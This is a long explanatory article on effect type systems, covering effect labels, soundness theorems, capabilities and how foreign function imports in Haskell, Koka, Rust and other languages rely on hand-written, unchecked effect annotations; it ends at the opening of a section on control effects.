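# What effect types guarantee when a program calls foreign code, a shell or an external service

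## Effects, effect types and calls that leave the program

A programming language's type system sorts values into kinds, such as numbers, text and dates, and checks code before it runs to reject any that would mix them up. A function of type Int → String takes a whole number and returns text, and the compiler rejects any call that passes it a date instead. The type describes the function's input and output but not anything else the function does, such as writing a file, sending an email or charging a credit card. These are side effects, or just effects, a term that covers anything a computation does besides returning a value.

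An effect type is a type that also lists the effects a computation may perform. Each entry in the list is an effect label, a name such as FileWrite or Billing, and the rules for working out the list form an effect system. Effect systems started in the 1980s, largely as an aid to optimising compilers. Programmers can also use them to restrict code they do not trust. The labels then tend to stand for actions outside the program, such as a call into a C library, a shell command or a request to another company's server. A compiler can check which of these calls a piece of code can make, but most of the difficulty lies in the separate question of what the calls then change.

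### Collecting labels through a program

Effect systems work with judgements, formal statements that the typing rules either derive or fail to derive. The basic one has the form

```
e : T ! E
```

and reads "expression e has type T with effects E". Wadler and Thiemann, in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, use this notation for an expression that yields a value of type T and whose effects stay within E. So E is an upper bound. A function with the label FileWrite may never actually write a file, and a programmer may always list more labels than the code needs.

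Take a shop whose software can give customers their money back. The function that does this has the type

```
refund : (Order, Cents) →{Billing} Receipt
```

The set on the arrow is the function's latent effect, the effect that occurs when code calls it. Mentioning `refund` or storing it in a variable has no effect. The definition `later = () => refund(order, 500)` also has the empty effect set ∅, because it builds a function without calling anything. The label Billing appears in the type of `later` and in the effects of any code that calls `later`.

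The rule for a call takes the union of the effects of working out which function to call, the effects of working out the argument, and the function's latent effect.

```
if    f : (A →L B) ! E1   and   a : A ! E2
then  f(a) : B ! E1 ∪ E2 ∪ L
```

In `refund(order, 500)` the first two sets are empty and the result is {Billing}. In `refund(findOrder(id), 500)`, where findOrder looks something up in a database, the argument adds DatabaseRead. A larger program works the same way. Here is one that settles a customer's claim, with the labels of each call on the right:

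```
settle(order) =
  claim = readClaim(order)                     {FileRead}
  if claim.approved
    then receipt = refund(order, claim.cents)  {Billing}
         appendLog(receipt)                    {FileWrite}
    else emailRefusal(order)                   {Email}
```

The approved branch has the effects {Billing} ∪ {FileWrite}, the other branch has {Email}, and the test has none. Including the first line, the body of settle has the effects {FileRead, Billing, FileWrite, Email}, and this set becomes the latent effect of settle.

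In *Types and Effects*, an early and detailed account of an effect system, Lucassen (1987) calls his own rule for conditionals "rather conservative" because it counts the effects of both branches, although any single run takes only one. He mentions that effects could instead depend on the outcome of the test, but does not pursue the idea. This reflects a wider decision in the thesis that effect specifications may not depend on values that exist only at run time, because a compiler cannot in general work those values out in advance.

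A set of labels does not record amounts, counts or order. The shop's program has the same label set whether claim.cents is 500 or 500,000, and whether it issues one refund or a thousand in a loop, since {Billing} ∪ {Billing} is {Billing}. The set would also be the same if the program wrote its log entry before the refund instead of after it.

Functions that take other functions as arguments need one more device, an effect variable. A function that runs some action on every order in a list can have the type

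```
forEach : (List Order, Order →ε Unit) →ε Unit
```

where Unit is the type of a result that carries no information and ε stands for whatever effects the action has. Pass settle to forEach and ε becomes the four labels above. Pass a function that only adds up totals in its head, so to speak, and ε is empty. This was close to Lucassen's original problem. The compiler analyses of his day needed a map of which procedure calls which, and nobody can draw that map in general once procedures travel through a program as values. With the latent effect in the type, the compiler can do without the map.

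### Label sets and monads

The first effect labels tracked the use of memory rather than payments or servers. The line of work goes back to Gifford and Lucassen's *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (1986), which by Lucassen's later account used a small, fixed set of effect classes. His thesis attached effects to regions, which are sets of writable memory locations, so a label could be (READ r), (WRITE r) or (ALLOC r) for a region r. Effect variables like the ε above appeared at the same stage, and effect polymorphism is the subject of Lucassen and Gifford's *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988). The labels were mainly for the compiler, which may swap two expressions or run them at the same time if neither writes to memory that the other reads or writes.

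The definition of the language describes memory, so the theory can define precisely what it means for a program to write to region r. It has no comparable definition for the effect label Billing.

*CallE* (Gariano, Noble and Servetto, 2019) presents an object-oriented language in which effects are names of methods (functions that belong to a class). Performing an effect means calling the method, and "what this means is up to the individual method in question". For example, a method called log appends text to the file log.txt. If every file operation carries a label, code whose only effect is log can append to that file and touch no other, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading only the body of log. The shop could similarly give refund its own label instead of the general Billing. A reviewer could then check the body of refund, but only as far as the line that contacts the payment provider.

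Haskell, a language in which ordinary functions have no side effects, tracks effects more coarsely, using monads. A monad here is a type that wraps a computation to keep its effects separate from pure code. The Haskell version of refund would return an `IO Receipt`, where IO means that getting the Receipt involves input or output. Wadler and Thiemann point out that IO lumps all input and output together, and that dialects of Haskell extend it to procedures written in other languages. Issuing a refund and reading the system clock are therefore both marked IO. The two approaches are closely related, with label sets acting as a finer-grained version of IO. A function with effects E on its arrow corresponds to a pure function that returns a monadic computation labelled with E, and Wadler and Thiemann show that the translation from one form to the other preserves types.

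The designer chooses how finely to distinguish effects. The *Effect Polymorphism* page in the manual for Flix, a language with effect sets, gives an example function, copyFile, with the set {FsRead, FsWrite, IO}.

### Capabilities recorded in types

The other main style is based on permission. A capability is a program value that code must hold to perform an effect, such as an open file or an object that represents the shop's account with its payment provider. Code without the account object cannot issue refunds, because it has nothing to call `refund` on.

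Scala, a language that compiles mainly to the Java platform, has an experimental extension that records capabilities in types. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* introduces the notation `A^{c}` for values of type `A` that can access the capability `c`, where `{c}` is called the capture set. If `shop` is a capability with a method `refund`, the function `() => shop.refund(order, 500)` has the type `() ->{shop} Receipt`, and the compiler rejects it where the code requires a pure function, which is one with an empty capture set.

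A label such as Billing names a kind of action, whereas an entry in a capture set, such as `shop`, names a particular object. A program with a test account and a live account can therefore hold two capabilities, and the types show which of them a function can reach. With plain labels, somebody would have had to invent two labels beforehand. But code that holds `shop` can normally call every method the object offers, so if that object can both issue refunds and charge cards, the capture set does not show which one the code does. Capture sets also let the compiler limit how long a permission lasts. In one of the manual's examples, a function opens a log file, lends a logger to other code and closes the file afterwards. The compiler rejects any attempt by the borrowing code to return something that still holds the logger.

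Tang and Lindley (2025), in *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects*, distinguish effects as what computations do when they run from effects as capabilities that the context provides. They translate a core language of each style into a single calculus and prove that the translations preserve types and run-time behaviour. In that calculus, an effectful operation is a name with a type signature. Their running example, yield, takes a whole number and returns no meaningful value, and a refund operation could be declared in the same way. Both styles therefore limit which operations code may invoke. Moving from labels to capabilities changes what programmers can express about permission, but the signature still cannot describe what happens in the provider's database.

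### Three exits

A program can get something done outside its own language in three main ways, and refund could use any of them.

A program can call a foreign function, which is a function written in another language whose body the type checker cannot read. For example, a payment provider might supply a C library that a shop's program loads and calls directly. The C code runs in the same process as the program, alongside its data. Ordinary file access usually ends in a foreign call too, when the standard library passes the request to the operating system.

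A program can start a subprocess, a separate program with its own memory. For example, the shop might run `payctl refund 1182 500`. The calling program passes a list of strings and some inherited settings, and normally gets back text and a numeric exit code.

A program can also send a request over a network to a remote service, which another organisation may own, change without notice or switch off. The only evidence of what the service did is its reply, if one arrives.

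`refund` has the type `(Order, Cents) →{Billing} Receipt` in all three versions, so replacing the C library with a web request would not change it. This is good for everyday programming, since programmers who call `refund` should not have to care how it works. But the three versions fail in quite different ways, and the type doesn't show which failures to expect.

Exits can also nest, as when a subprocess contacts a server or a C library starts a subprocess. This also happens with the tool calls of AI agents, meaning programs in which a language model picks the next action. A tool call is a request that the surrounding software carries out for the model through one or more of the same three exits. For example, a tool for running shell commands starts a subprocess, and if the command is an upload, the subprocess also contacts a remote service.

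### What follows a call

Suppose the shop's program calls `refund(order, 500)`, which sends a request to the payment provider. The invocation is the program issuing the call, and the execution is the provider carrying it out. If the execution succeeds, it produces a durable effect, a change in the outside world that remains after the call ends. Here, the provider's ledger now credits the customer with 500 cents. Other people and systems then bring about further consequences. The customer's bank posts the credit, a nightly job closes the order, and a fraud filter flags the customer for a third refund in one month.

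None of these events guarantees the next. If the network is down, the invocation happens but the execution does not. If the customer's card account has closed, the provider may process the request but decline it, leaving the ledger unchanged. A networking library that resends slow requests can turn one invocation into two executions, and perhaps two credits. The Receipt does not prove which events occurred, because the provider's software supplies its contents and the type guarantees only that they have the right structure.

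The label Billing and the effect soundness theorem both concern whether a program invokes an operation. Under the theorem, a well-typed program performs no operation whose label is missing from its type.

A function whose type lacks an effect label can still cause that effect through another program. For example, a function with the effects {FileWrite} cannot call refund, but it can add a line to a file named pending-refunds.csv. If a nightly job reads that file and pays out whatever is listed there, the function's write leads to a payment. The function's type is still accurate because the second program makes the payment, and that program should have its own Billing label.

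Any claim of this sort rests on a trusted base, which is everything that must behave as assumed for the guarantee to hold. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about the trusted base of a system in which AI agents act by writing short Scala programs. That base consists of the Scala compiler, the runtime that executes the checked code, an optional local language model for classified material, and a gateway library, meaning a library through which all access to files, processes and the network must pass.

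The size of the trusted base depends on the claim. To conclude that emailRefusal never calls refund, the shop has to trust its compiler and runtime, the hand-written labels on the lowest-level functions, and the absence of any language feature that lets code bypass the checker. To conclude that a customer gets 500 cents back exactly once, it must also trust the payment library, the network code that controls resending, and the provider's servers and bookkeeping, none of which its compiler has checked.

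## What effect soundness proves, and where the proof stops

The shop's compiler works out the effects of settle, {FileRead, Billing, FileWrite, Email}, without running it. The effect soundness theorem connects that set to what the program does when it runs. Stating the theorem exactly requires a definition of a run, which must include something outside the program to answer its requests.

### The theorem over traces

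In research languages for effects, `op(v; y.c)` represents a request to the outside. The name of the operation is op, v is its argument, and c is the rest of the program, which continues with the answer in place of y. A run therefore alternates between internal computation and requests. *What is algebraic about algebraic effects and handlers?* (2018) describes computations this way, and its examples of operations include printing, reading the keyboard and launching missiles.

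The environment is whatever supplies the answers. The theorem requires only that each answer have the declared type, so a call to refund must get a Receipt back. Apart from that, the environment can do anything. It can approve every claim, answer the same question differently on two occasions, or leave a request unanswered forever. The trace of a run is the list of operations the program requested, with their arguments and answers. One trace of settle is

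```
readClaim(order 1182)      ⇒  approved, 500 cents
refund(order 1182, 500)    ⇒  receipt 77
appendLog(receipt 77)      ⇒  ()
```

where is the only value of type Unit. In an environment that rejects the claim, the trace has two entries, readClaim and emailRefusal. The theorem covers both cases and all others:

```
If    c : T ! E
then  for every environment,
      for every run of c against that environment,
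      and for every operation op in the trace of that run,
      label(op) ∈ E
```

Effect soundness holds in every environment, including hostile ones, while testing can only try the environments that the testers thought of. Soundness also holds for runs that never end, because any operation in an endless run happens after finitely many steps.

Published versions of the theorem usually cover a shorter part of the run. In *No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers*, Kammar and Pretnar (2016) use effect sets that list individual operations instead of labels for groups of operations. They prove that a program of type A with effects E is always in one of three situations. It can take an internal step and still have type A and effects E. It can have finished with a value of type A. Or it can be calling an operation in E with an argument of the declared type, and then the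 rest of the program has type A and effects E for any answer of the declared type. Their result therefore applies again after each such answer, and repeating it for as long as the run lasts gives the theorem over traces.

### The proof and its table of operations

The proof is by induction on the number of steps and uses two lemmas, preservation and progress. By preservation, a step never changes a program's type or gives it an effect outside E. By progress, a well-typed program that has not finished can either take a step or make a request that E allows. Together they mean that the program fits E throughout the run and that any request it makes is in E.

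Most cases of preservation are easy to see in settle. Once readClaim has returned an approved claim, the conditional disappears and the approved branch remains. Its effects, {Billing, FileWrite}, are among the original four labels because the typing rule took the union of both branches. When the program calls an ordinary function, the function's body replaces the call. The checker has already recorded the body's effects as the function's latent effect, so this step adds no new labels. When a request sits inside a larger expression, the rules move the request to the front and leave the remaining work after it, and the labels stay the same.

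The case of a primitive operation, such as refund, is different. The typing rule for it amounts to this:

```
if    the table lists  refund : (Order, Cents) → Receipt, with label Billing
and   order : Order  and  cents : Cents
then  refund(order, cents) : Receipt ! {Billing}
```

Here no function body replaces the call, so the induction uses the label in the table. People write these entries by hand for operations that end in foreign code. In *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers*, Bauer and Pretnar (2013) "presume given" a collection of effects, each with a signature that lists its operations and their types. If someone at the shop changed the label of refund in the table from Billing to Email, the compiler would recompute the effects of every function, and the theorem would still hold with the same proof. No function in the shop would then have the label Billing, although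 customers would still be getting refunds.

A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, does not help with this. Both pairs of researchers checked their safety theorems in one called Twelf. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) does the same on a larger scale for AI agents. It presents a typed language for combining calls to language models and tools, with 42 theorems in the proof assistant Coq. For tool calls, its progress theorem relies on external functions being "total by assumption", meaning that they return an answer for every input. Coq can confirm that progress follows from this assumption, but not that a particular tool always answers. Liu's types also do not record which effects a tool has, and he leaves an effect system for tools to later work.

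There is little reason to doubt the theorem's step from the table to the trace, at least for the idealised languages used in the proofs. *Contextual Modal Types for Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (2021) derives the special case in which E is empty from the same two lemmas, and *Abstracting Effect Systems for Algebraic Effect Handlers* (2024) proves safety for any effect system that meets a few stated conditions. *Monadic type-and-effect soundness* (Dagnino, Giannini and Zucca, 2025) proves, for any language that fits its framework, that progress and preservation imply soundness. But the theorem does not cover the step from the trace to the outside world. Bauer and Pretnar write that "operations do not actually perform effects". In their language an operation is a suspended computation waiting for an answer, and they leave out the built-in code that would deal with the external environment.

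### Two billing services with the same receipts

Reasoning about what happens on the other side of a request requires a model of the environment with its own state. *Runners in action* (2019) provides one, called a runner, and uses it for the external resources that even a pure language has to deal with at the top level. *Asynchronous Effects* (2020) summarises a runner as a set of functions, one for each operation. Each function takes the operation's argument and the resource's current state, and returns an answer and a new state.

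Consider two billing services for the shop. Each service's state is the next receipt number, n, and a ledger of what customers have received.

```
live service:   refund(o, c)  in state (n, ledger)
                answer:     receipt n for order o, c cents
                new state:  (n+1, ledger with c more for o's customer)

dummy service:  refund(o, c)  in state (n, ledger)
                answer:     receipt n for order o, c cents
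                new state:  (n+1, ledger)
```

Suppose the same program runs against each service, starting from n = 77, and all other operations give the same answers in both runs. The program makes the same first request in both runs, since nothing has yet differed. The answer depends only on n, o and c, so both services return the same receipt, and both then have n = 78. The same reasoning applies to every later request, so the two traces are equal after any number of steps, even though the customer has 500 cents more in one ledger than in the other.

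Anything computed from the program and its trace must therefore be the same for both services. This includes the shop's log, any audit report based on that log, every decision the program makes while running, and the effect type, which the compiler produces from the program alone. None of these can be evidence that the money moved unless something else rules out the dummy service.

A program could detect the dummy service above if the provider also offered an operation `balance`, which returns what a customer has received, because the balance would stay the same after a refund. Kammar and Pretnar give a similar small example. They define two handlers, pieces of code inside the program that supply the answers to operations, for reading and writing a stored value. One works correctly, while the other ignores every write and returns "true" for every read. Both fit the declared types, but a program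 can tell them apart by writing "false" and then reading the value.

A more careful dummy service keeps a second, fake ledger and answers `balance` from that, which makes the traces equal again. To tell the two services apart, the shop has to ask someone whose answer depends on the real ledger, such as the customer's bank. This is sensible, but the conclusion then depends on the bank's answer being correct, and the shop's compiler can't check that any more than it can check the provider's answers.

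Dummy services are common. For example, a payment provider's test account accepts realistic requests but moves no money. Even if the shop's program has separate capabilities for its test and live accounts, the types do not show that the object called `live` connects to an account that pays out.

Whether Bauer and Pretnar's effect system can detect the dummy depends on where the dummy runs. If the shop writes it as a handler in its own program, which intercepts each refund request and returns an invented receipt, the system can remove the label. The effects of settle, run inside that handler, are {FileRead, FileWrite, Email}, and the compiler has shown that no refund request leaves the handler. If the same dummy runs on the provider's server, the shop's program and its effects are unchanged.

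### What the theorem leaves open

The trace includes some of what the effect set leaves out, such as whether a permitted call happens and what its argument is, so a log of calls would show both. By the theorem, refund receives an Order and an amount in Cents, but a bug that pays one customer's claim amount to another customer breaks no typing rule. A more detailed type could also rule out some traces in advance. For instance, some instances of Dagnino and colleagues' framework constrain the order of outputs to different locations, which would be enough to require a log entry before each refund.

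Neither the effect set nor the trace records whether the service executes the refund, whether the refund is permanent, or what further consequences it has. The provider may credit the customer and then reverse the credit a week later, long after the program has ended, because the refund looked fraudulent. The live and dummy services differ only in whether they execute the refund, and neither the program nor its trace can be used to tell them apart. A finer analysis of the shop's code would not distinguish them either.

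### What a missing label rules out

The labels in a trace are always a subset of E, so if a label is missing from E, no run contains an operation with that label. If E includes a label, a particular run may or may not contain such an operation. *Reading, Writing and Relations* (Benton, Kennedy and colleagues, 2006) makes the same point about effect systems for memory. These systems overestimate what a program may do, so a reader can learn from them only that the program will definitely not read, or definitely not write, particular variables. If a programmer gave every function in the shop every label, the theorem would still be true, but nobody could learn anything from the types.

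A missing label can also support a conclusion about the outside world, given an assumption about the services. Suppose that refund is the only operation in the table that changes the provider's ledger. Then a function without the label Billing leaves the ledger unchanged. This follows by another induction, since each operation in the function's trace leaves the ledger unchanged. The conclusion holds whether the shop uses the live service or the dummy. It would fail if the email company also issued refunds, or if some other program acted on what this one wrote. Concluding from the presence of Billing that a customer received 500 cents would require knowing that the call took place, that it had the right arguments, and which service answered it.

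All this depends on every outside action passing through a labelled operation. An action can avoid this in the language of Gariano and colleagues, where effects are names of methods. In one of their examples, a method called set-window, written in another language, redraws the screen but has an empty effect list. The type checker accepts the empty list because the method has no body to check. Gariano and colleagues leave the list empty deliberately, since set-window is private and the only public method that calls it has a label. If set-window were public, any code could redraw the screen without a label.

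A missing label in that language also needs careful reading, because a listed effect can include an unlisted one. A method whose only listed effect is log appends to a file whenever it calls log, even though append, the general file-appending method, is not among its listed effects. To establish that a method can never call append, a reader has to check that append is absent from the method's effects, from the effects of the methods listed there, and so on down. Gariano and colleagues state their soundness results with this in mind, and give informal sketches by induction on the depth of nested calls instead of full proofs.

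Even with perfect labels, a program can affect its surroundings without performing an operation, for example by failing to terminate. Bauer and Pretnar state their safety result for terminating computations, and their language has recursive functions, so a function with no effects can run forever. If the shop's nightly job calls such a function before it closes the day's orders, the orders stay open. Liu proves that an agent with a limit of n rounds stops after at most n rounds, but assumes that every model call and tool call stops too.

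The basic theorem covers only operations, so it also doesn't restrict resource use or timing. A function that adds up totals with an empty effect set can still take all the memory on a machine and crash the payment software running there. Timing can also carry information. A function whose only label is Email might do a second of pointless arithmetic before each message about a large claim and none before the others. Anyone who records when the messages arrive could then tell which claims are large. A language designer could add labels for some of these things.

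### Calls made and changes observed

So far an effect type has been a bound on which operations a program calls. There is another way to read it, as a bound on which changes somebody could observe afterwards. Benton and colleagues compare the two for a command C and a variable X, where the effect in question is writing to X. On the operational reading, C does not write X if no trace of C contains a write to X. On the observational reading, it is enough that X ends with the value it started with:

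```
for all memory states S and S′:
    if C started in S finishes in S′,  then  S′(X) = S(X)
```

A command that adds one to X and then subtracts one writes X on the operational reading but not on the observational one.

Benton and colleagues prefer the observational reading. They argue that the operational one is too restrictive and behaves badly when a compiler replaces code with equivalent code, since two programs with the same behaviour can have different traces. Their reading lets them justify optimisations such as deleting a computation that writes nothing and whose result is unused. A compiler may also replace two identical computations in a row with one if they do not read any location that they write. Benton and colleagues interpret each effect set as a collection of relations between memory states that the computation must preserve, with larger sets requiring it to preserve fewer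 relations. They then prove that a computation leaves every location outside its write set unchanged.

The observational reading bounds changes of state instead of calls, which seems to be just what the shop wants. It works for memory because the theory includes memory. In their language a state is a function from variable names to whole numbers, and reading and writing are defined exactly in terms of that function. For billing, somebody would first have to add the provider's ledger to the state and define what refund does to it. Under that definition, refund would write the ledger with the live service but not with the dummy, even though the calls are the same. The observational reading is more useful than a bound on calls, but only after somebody has settled which service the program is calling.

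The observational reading also fits payments less well than it fits variables. Suppose the shop charges a card 500 cents and then refunds them. The final balance is unchanged, so on this reading the program has not written it. But the customer may have seen the charge, and another purchase may have failed in between because the card was at its limit. Benton and colleagues can ignore intermediate values because they consider only sequential programs, where no other code is running that could read them. They also note that the definition does not constrain runs that never finish. A program that charges the card and then hangs before the refund therefore satisfies the definition, because there is no final state to compare. The operational reading is usually safer for actions on the outside world, where other people can see the intermediate states.

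### Writing the outcome into the type

One might object that all of this is the fault of a crude type. Some languages allow a type to include a logical condition, and the shop could use one to put the outcome into the type of refund:

```
refund : (o : Order, c : Cents) →{Billing}
         { r : Receipt | o's customer has c cents more than before the call }
```

A checker could use a type like this to prove that `settle` credits the customer with exactly `claim.cents` on the approved branch, and to reject a version of `settle` that calls `refund` twice.

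For an ordinary function, the checker would also go through the body to confirm that the condition holds when the function returns. Since refund is a primitive operation and has no body, the checker takes the condition as an axiom, listed in the table with the argument types, the answer type and the label. If the provider's server is the dummy service, the axiom is false, but the program still passes every check, including the proof about claim.cents.

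The theory of effects has a well-developed way to write such axioms, as equations between programs. *What is algebraic about algebraic effects and handlers?* lists the equations for memory. One states that reading a location right after writing to it gives the value written. Kammar and Pretnar's handler that ignores writes breaks this equation, so the equations distinguish their two handlers, which the types could not do. For input and output, the same paper lists two operations, print and read, and no equations.

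Someone also has to show that the equations hold. Bauer and Pretnar let programmers write any handler and prove afterwards that it satisfies the equations. They do this for a handler that implements memory, which is possible because they have the handler's code. The provider's server plays the handler's role for the shop. The shop could write an equation by which a refund of c cents raises the next balance by c, but it can't prove the equation without the server's code. In any case, the dummy service with the pretend ledger satisfies that equation.

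A proof from such an axiom is still useful, and verified systems that reason about disks or networks also start from an assumed model of them. If a customer of the shop does not get the money and the proof about settle is correct, the fault must be in the table entry for refund or elsewhere in the trusted base. The shop can start by comparing that entry with a bank statement.

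## Foreign functions: a type written by hand for code the checker cannot read

If the payment provider supplies refund as a C library, someone at the shop has to write its entry in the table of operations. They do this with an import declaration, which gives the C function a name and a type in the shop's programming language. The checker can't read the C code, so the type is a trusted annotation, which the checker accepts without verifying.

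### How an import gets its type

For a function written in the typed language itself, the typing rule has a premise about the body:

```
if    x : A  implies  body : B ! E
then  the definition  f(x) = body  gives  f : A →E B
```

An import declaration has no body, only the name of some compiled code:

```
if    values of types A and B can pass between the two languages
then  the declaration  import "f" : A →E B  gives  f : A →E B
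```

In the second rule, E appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises, so the checker accepts the type whether the author writes {Billing}, {Email} or ∅ for refund.

The compiler reads the declaration and checks that it can pass the argument and result types to and from C, as it can with numbers and addresses. It then records the signature and generates a call to a function named f. The ordinary rule for calls applies, so the labels in E spread through the program as if the compiler had worked them out itself. Later the linker, a tool that joins separately compiled pieces into one program, looks for a C function with that name. Compiled C code normally lists functions by name without their types, so the linker has no types to compare.

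The ordinary half of the type, the A and the B, depends just as much on the author. The Haskell language report's chapter *Foreign Function Interface* does not require a compiler to check an import's Haskell type against the function's C type. A compiler could generate a C declaration from the Haskell type and have a C compiler check it, but Haskell types lack some information that C declarations contain. The author therefore has to get the details right, and some are obscure. C's int may have 16, 32 or 64 bits, which is why Haskell has a separate type for it, CInt. A C function written in an old style with a float parameter expects a double, a longer number format, so the import has to use that type instead. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, mostly follows this chapter, according to GHC's *Foreign function interface (FFI)*.

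### What an author can claim

Haskell offers two choices for effects, since the result type of an import either has IO in it or doesn't. Two of the report's examples are the C functions system, which runs a shell command, and sin:

```
foreign import ccall "static stdlib.h"
   system :: Ptr CChar -> IO CInt

foreign import ccall "math.h sin"
   sin :: CDouble -> CDouble
```

A programmer who leaves IO out of the second type asserts that sin is a true function, one that always gives the same result for the same arguments. If a C function imported without IO is not pure, the program's behaviour is undefined, which means that the language definition no longer limits what the program may do. A pure import does not need the word "unsafe"; Simon Peyton Jones, one of Haskell's designers, corrected his lecture notes on the language's *awkward squad* on this point in May 2005.

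Pure imports are worth allowing because if sin had to be in IO, so would every function that calculates an angle, and readers would learn very little from seeing IO in a type. A reasonable test is whether somebody could write the same function in pure Haskell, even if it ran slowly. This is possible for sine but not for anything that runs a shell command.

Koka, a research language with effect types, lets the programmer declare any list of effects for a foreign function. In *std/core/types*, the module that every Koka program imports, Leijen gives the effect alloc to the foreign function that creates a mutable reference and the effect write to the one that assigns to a reference. If the programmer leaves the effects out, Koka takes the function to be total, its term for having no effects. *The Koka Language Doc Updates* (Leijen, 2024) declares a C addition function this way, which is correct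 for addition, but Koka also takes a function to be total when the programmer has forgotten to list its effects.

One import in Koka's standard module exists only to change a type. The function `unsafe-no-local-cast` takes an action that uses local variables and returns the same action with the effect `local` removed from its type. Its foreign code is `"#1"`, which stands for the argument itself, so the action is unchanged when the program runs. Koka uses this import to hide changes to variables that no other code can observe. The checker ensures that the action works for any choice of local memory, which stops its variables from leaking out. Research on Haskell showed that this is enough to justify removing the effect, and the compiler relies on that result without checking it.

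Effekt, another research language, has the opposite default. According to Effekt's *FFI (Foreign Function Interface)*, programmers should annotate each import by hand, and an import without an annotation counts as `io`. Even this default can be wrong. Two of the manual's examples, which create and change a reference in JavaScript, have no annotation, but according to a later passage they should have had `global` because they allocate global memory. The default gives them types that include input and output, which they do not perform, and omit global memory.

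Flix, which runs on the Java platform, is also cautious and by default gives a call to a Java method the effect IO. Gariano and colleagues' checker accepts any effect list on a foreign method, but they suggest that an implementation could give fixed lists to foreign methods declared in untrusted code. This seems sensible for the shop, because a plug-in from a stranger could still import C functions but could not choose their effect labels.

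Rust, a systems language whose compiler rules out memory errors in ordinary code, asks authors for a different kind of claim. A Rust function type has no effect labels, and an import is either safe or unsafe to call. Rust's *Unsafe extern blocks* gives this example, slightly shortened here:

```
unsafe extern "C" {
    pub safe fn sqrt(x: f64) -> f64;
    pub unsafe fn strlen(p: *const std::ffi::c_char) -> usize;
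    pub fn free(p: *mut core::ffi::c_void);
}
```

The programmer marks sqrt safe because it accepts any number. The function strlen measures a piece of text and needs a valid address, so it is unsafe, and free has no mark, so it is unsafe by default. Since the 2024 edition of the language, the programmer must also write `unsafe` in front of the whole block, because the compiler cannot check the signatures inside. According to the Rust proposal behind the change, the keyword shows where the proof obligation lies. It doesn't show that anybody has met it, and in migrated code it may show only that somebody ran an automatic tool, which adds the keyword without checking any signatures.

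A function that is safe in this sense can still have destructive effects. For example, a programmer can correctly mark a C function as safe if it takes no arguments and deletes every file on the disk without a memory error.

Vx is an early-stage systems language with similar marks and a stronger claim about effects. To open a file through its standard library, code must hold a capability called a right. Kumar (2026), in *Vx*, describes the mark `safe fn` on a foreign function as an "unchecked promise". One of his tests declared C's `system` as safe and then ran a shell command from ordinary code that held no right. Calls to foreign functions marked this way look like any other safe call. The compiler option `-audit` lists the declarations, and `-no-trusted-code` rejects them in a chosen package, so a new version of that package can't add one unnoticed.

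Vx's import rule is also one of the few with a premise that protects capabilities. A foreign function marked safe cannot return a value of a type that only the type's own source file may construct, and rights have such types. The C function can still open a file itself, but it cannot return a forged right for typed code to pass around.

| Language | What the author claims | If the author makes no claim |
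|---|---|---|
| Haskell | A pure type or an IO type | The author must write a type, and a type without IO is pure |
| Koka | Any list of effects | No effects |
| Effekt | Any list of captures | io |
| Flix, for Java methods | Usually nothing | IO |
| Rust | Safe or unsafe to call | Unsafe |
| Vx | Safe or unsafe to call | Unsafe |

### A counter imported as pure

A wrong claim of purity can change what a program does, as well as what its types tell a reader. Take a C function that returns its argument and adds one to a counter:

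```
static int count = 0;

int f(int x) {
    count = count + 1;
    return x;
}
```

Suppose a programmer imports f with the pure type `CInt -> CInt`. As written, the expression f(1) + f(1) calls f twice, gives 2 and leaves the counter at 2. Compilers look for repeated work, though, and a pure function need not run twice on the same argument. The compiler can therefore turn the expression into

```
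y = f(1)
y + y
```

which still gives 2 but calls f only once. If the program never uses the sum, the compiler can delete the expression, and f never runs. In Haskell this happens even without an optimising compiler, because a program evaluates an expression only when it needs the value.

| | Calls to f | Counter afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal calls merged | 1 | 1 | 2 |
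| Sum never used | 0 | 0 | none |

Both changes are correct for code that writes nothing, as Benton and colleagues proved for their language. The error is not in the compiler but in the import declaration, which wrongly types f as writing nothing.

A mistake like this is hard to find by testing, because the value is 2 whenever the program computes it, and the function always returns the same result for the same argument. The mistake would be easier to notice if f returned the counter instead of x. The expression would then give 1 + 2 = 3 as written and 1 + 1 = 2 after merging, so two builds of the same program could give different results.

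With the type `CInt -> IO CInt`, the programmer has to write the two calls as separate steps:

```
do a <- f 1
   b <- f 1
   return (a + b)
```

Running these steps always calls f twice, whether or not anything uses the sum. HaskellWiki's *IO inside* gives the general rule that only I/O actions may make changes outside the Haskell program. The type checker enforces this rule in ordinary Haskell code, but for a foreign import the rule holds only if the author writes the correct type.

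The same errors can occur when the foreign code updates the payment provider's ledger instead of a counter. If the shop imports refund with an empty effect set, the compiler can merge two 500-cent refunds on the same order, one for each of two broken cups, into one. If a function calls refund and ignores the Receipt, the compiler may remove the call, so the customer gets no money. The type of settle also loses the label Billing, so a reviewer who searches for code that can issue refunds won't find settle.

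A wrong label is less harmful here than a missing one. If the author writes Email instead of Billing, the compiler still treats the call as having an effect and leaves it in place.

### When C code calls back

C code can also call a function that the typed program has given it. Suppose the provider's library has a function that reads a file of pending orders and runs some action on each one. An accurate import would be

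```
forEachPending : (Order →ε Unit) →{FileRead} ∪ ε Unit
```

where ε again stands for whatever effects the action has. The author has to remember the second ε. Without it, the shop can pass in settle and issue refunds from code whose type lists only FileRead. The labels of refund and settle are both correct, and the import has dropped them.

The type also assumes that the library calls the action before returning. A library could store the action and run it an hour later. The refunds would then go out during an unrelated call to the library, perhaps one whose type doesn't include Billing.

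Haskell has the same gap. A program can turn an action of type `IO ()` into an address that C code can call. The address has type `FunPtr (IO ())`, which still shows the IO. But a programmer can then import a C function that runs the action and declare the function's type as `FunPtr (IO ()) -> CInt`, which has no IO in its result. That declaration is the only part of this program that the type checker can't verify.

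Callbacks also cause trouble with memory. A Haskell import is marked safe or unsafe, which here refers to callbacks. A safe call prepares the Haskell system for a callback but is slower. An unsafe call skips this preparation, and the program's behaviour is undefined if the C code calls back. Even during a safe call, a callback may start the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory and may move or delete data whose address the C code still holds.

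### Control effects and the C stack

Some effects change which code runs next. An exception abandons the current work and jumps to the error-handling code. An effect handler can suspend a computation, answer its request and resume it later. Both depend on the stack, where a program keeps a frame for each unfinished call.

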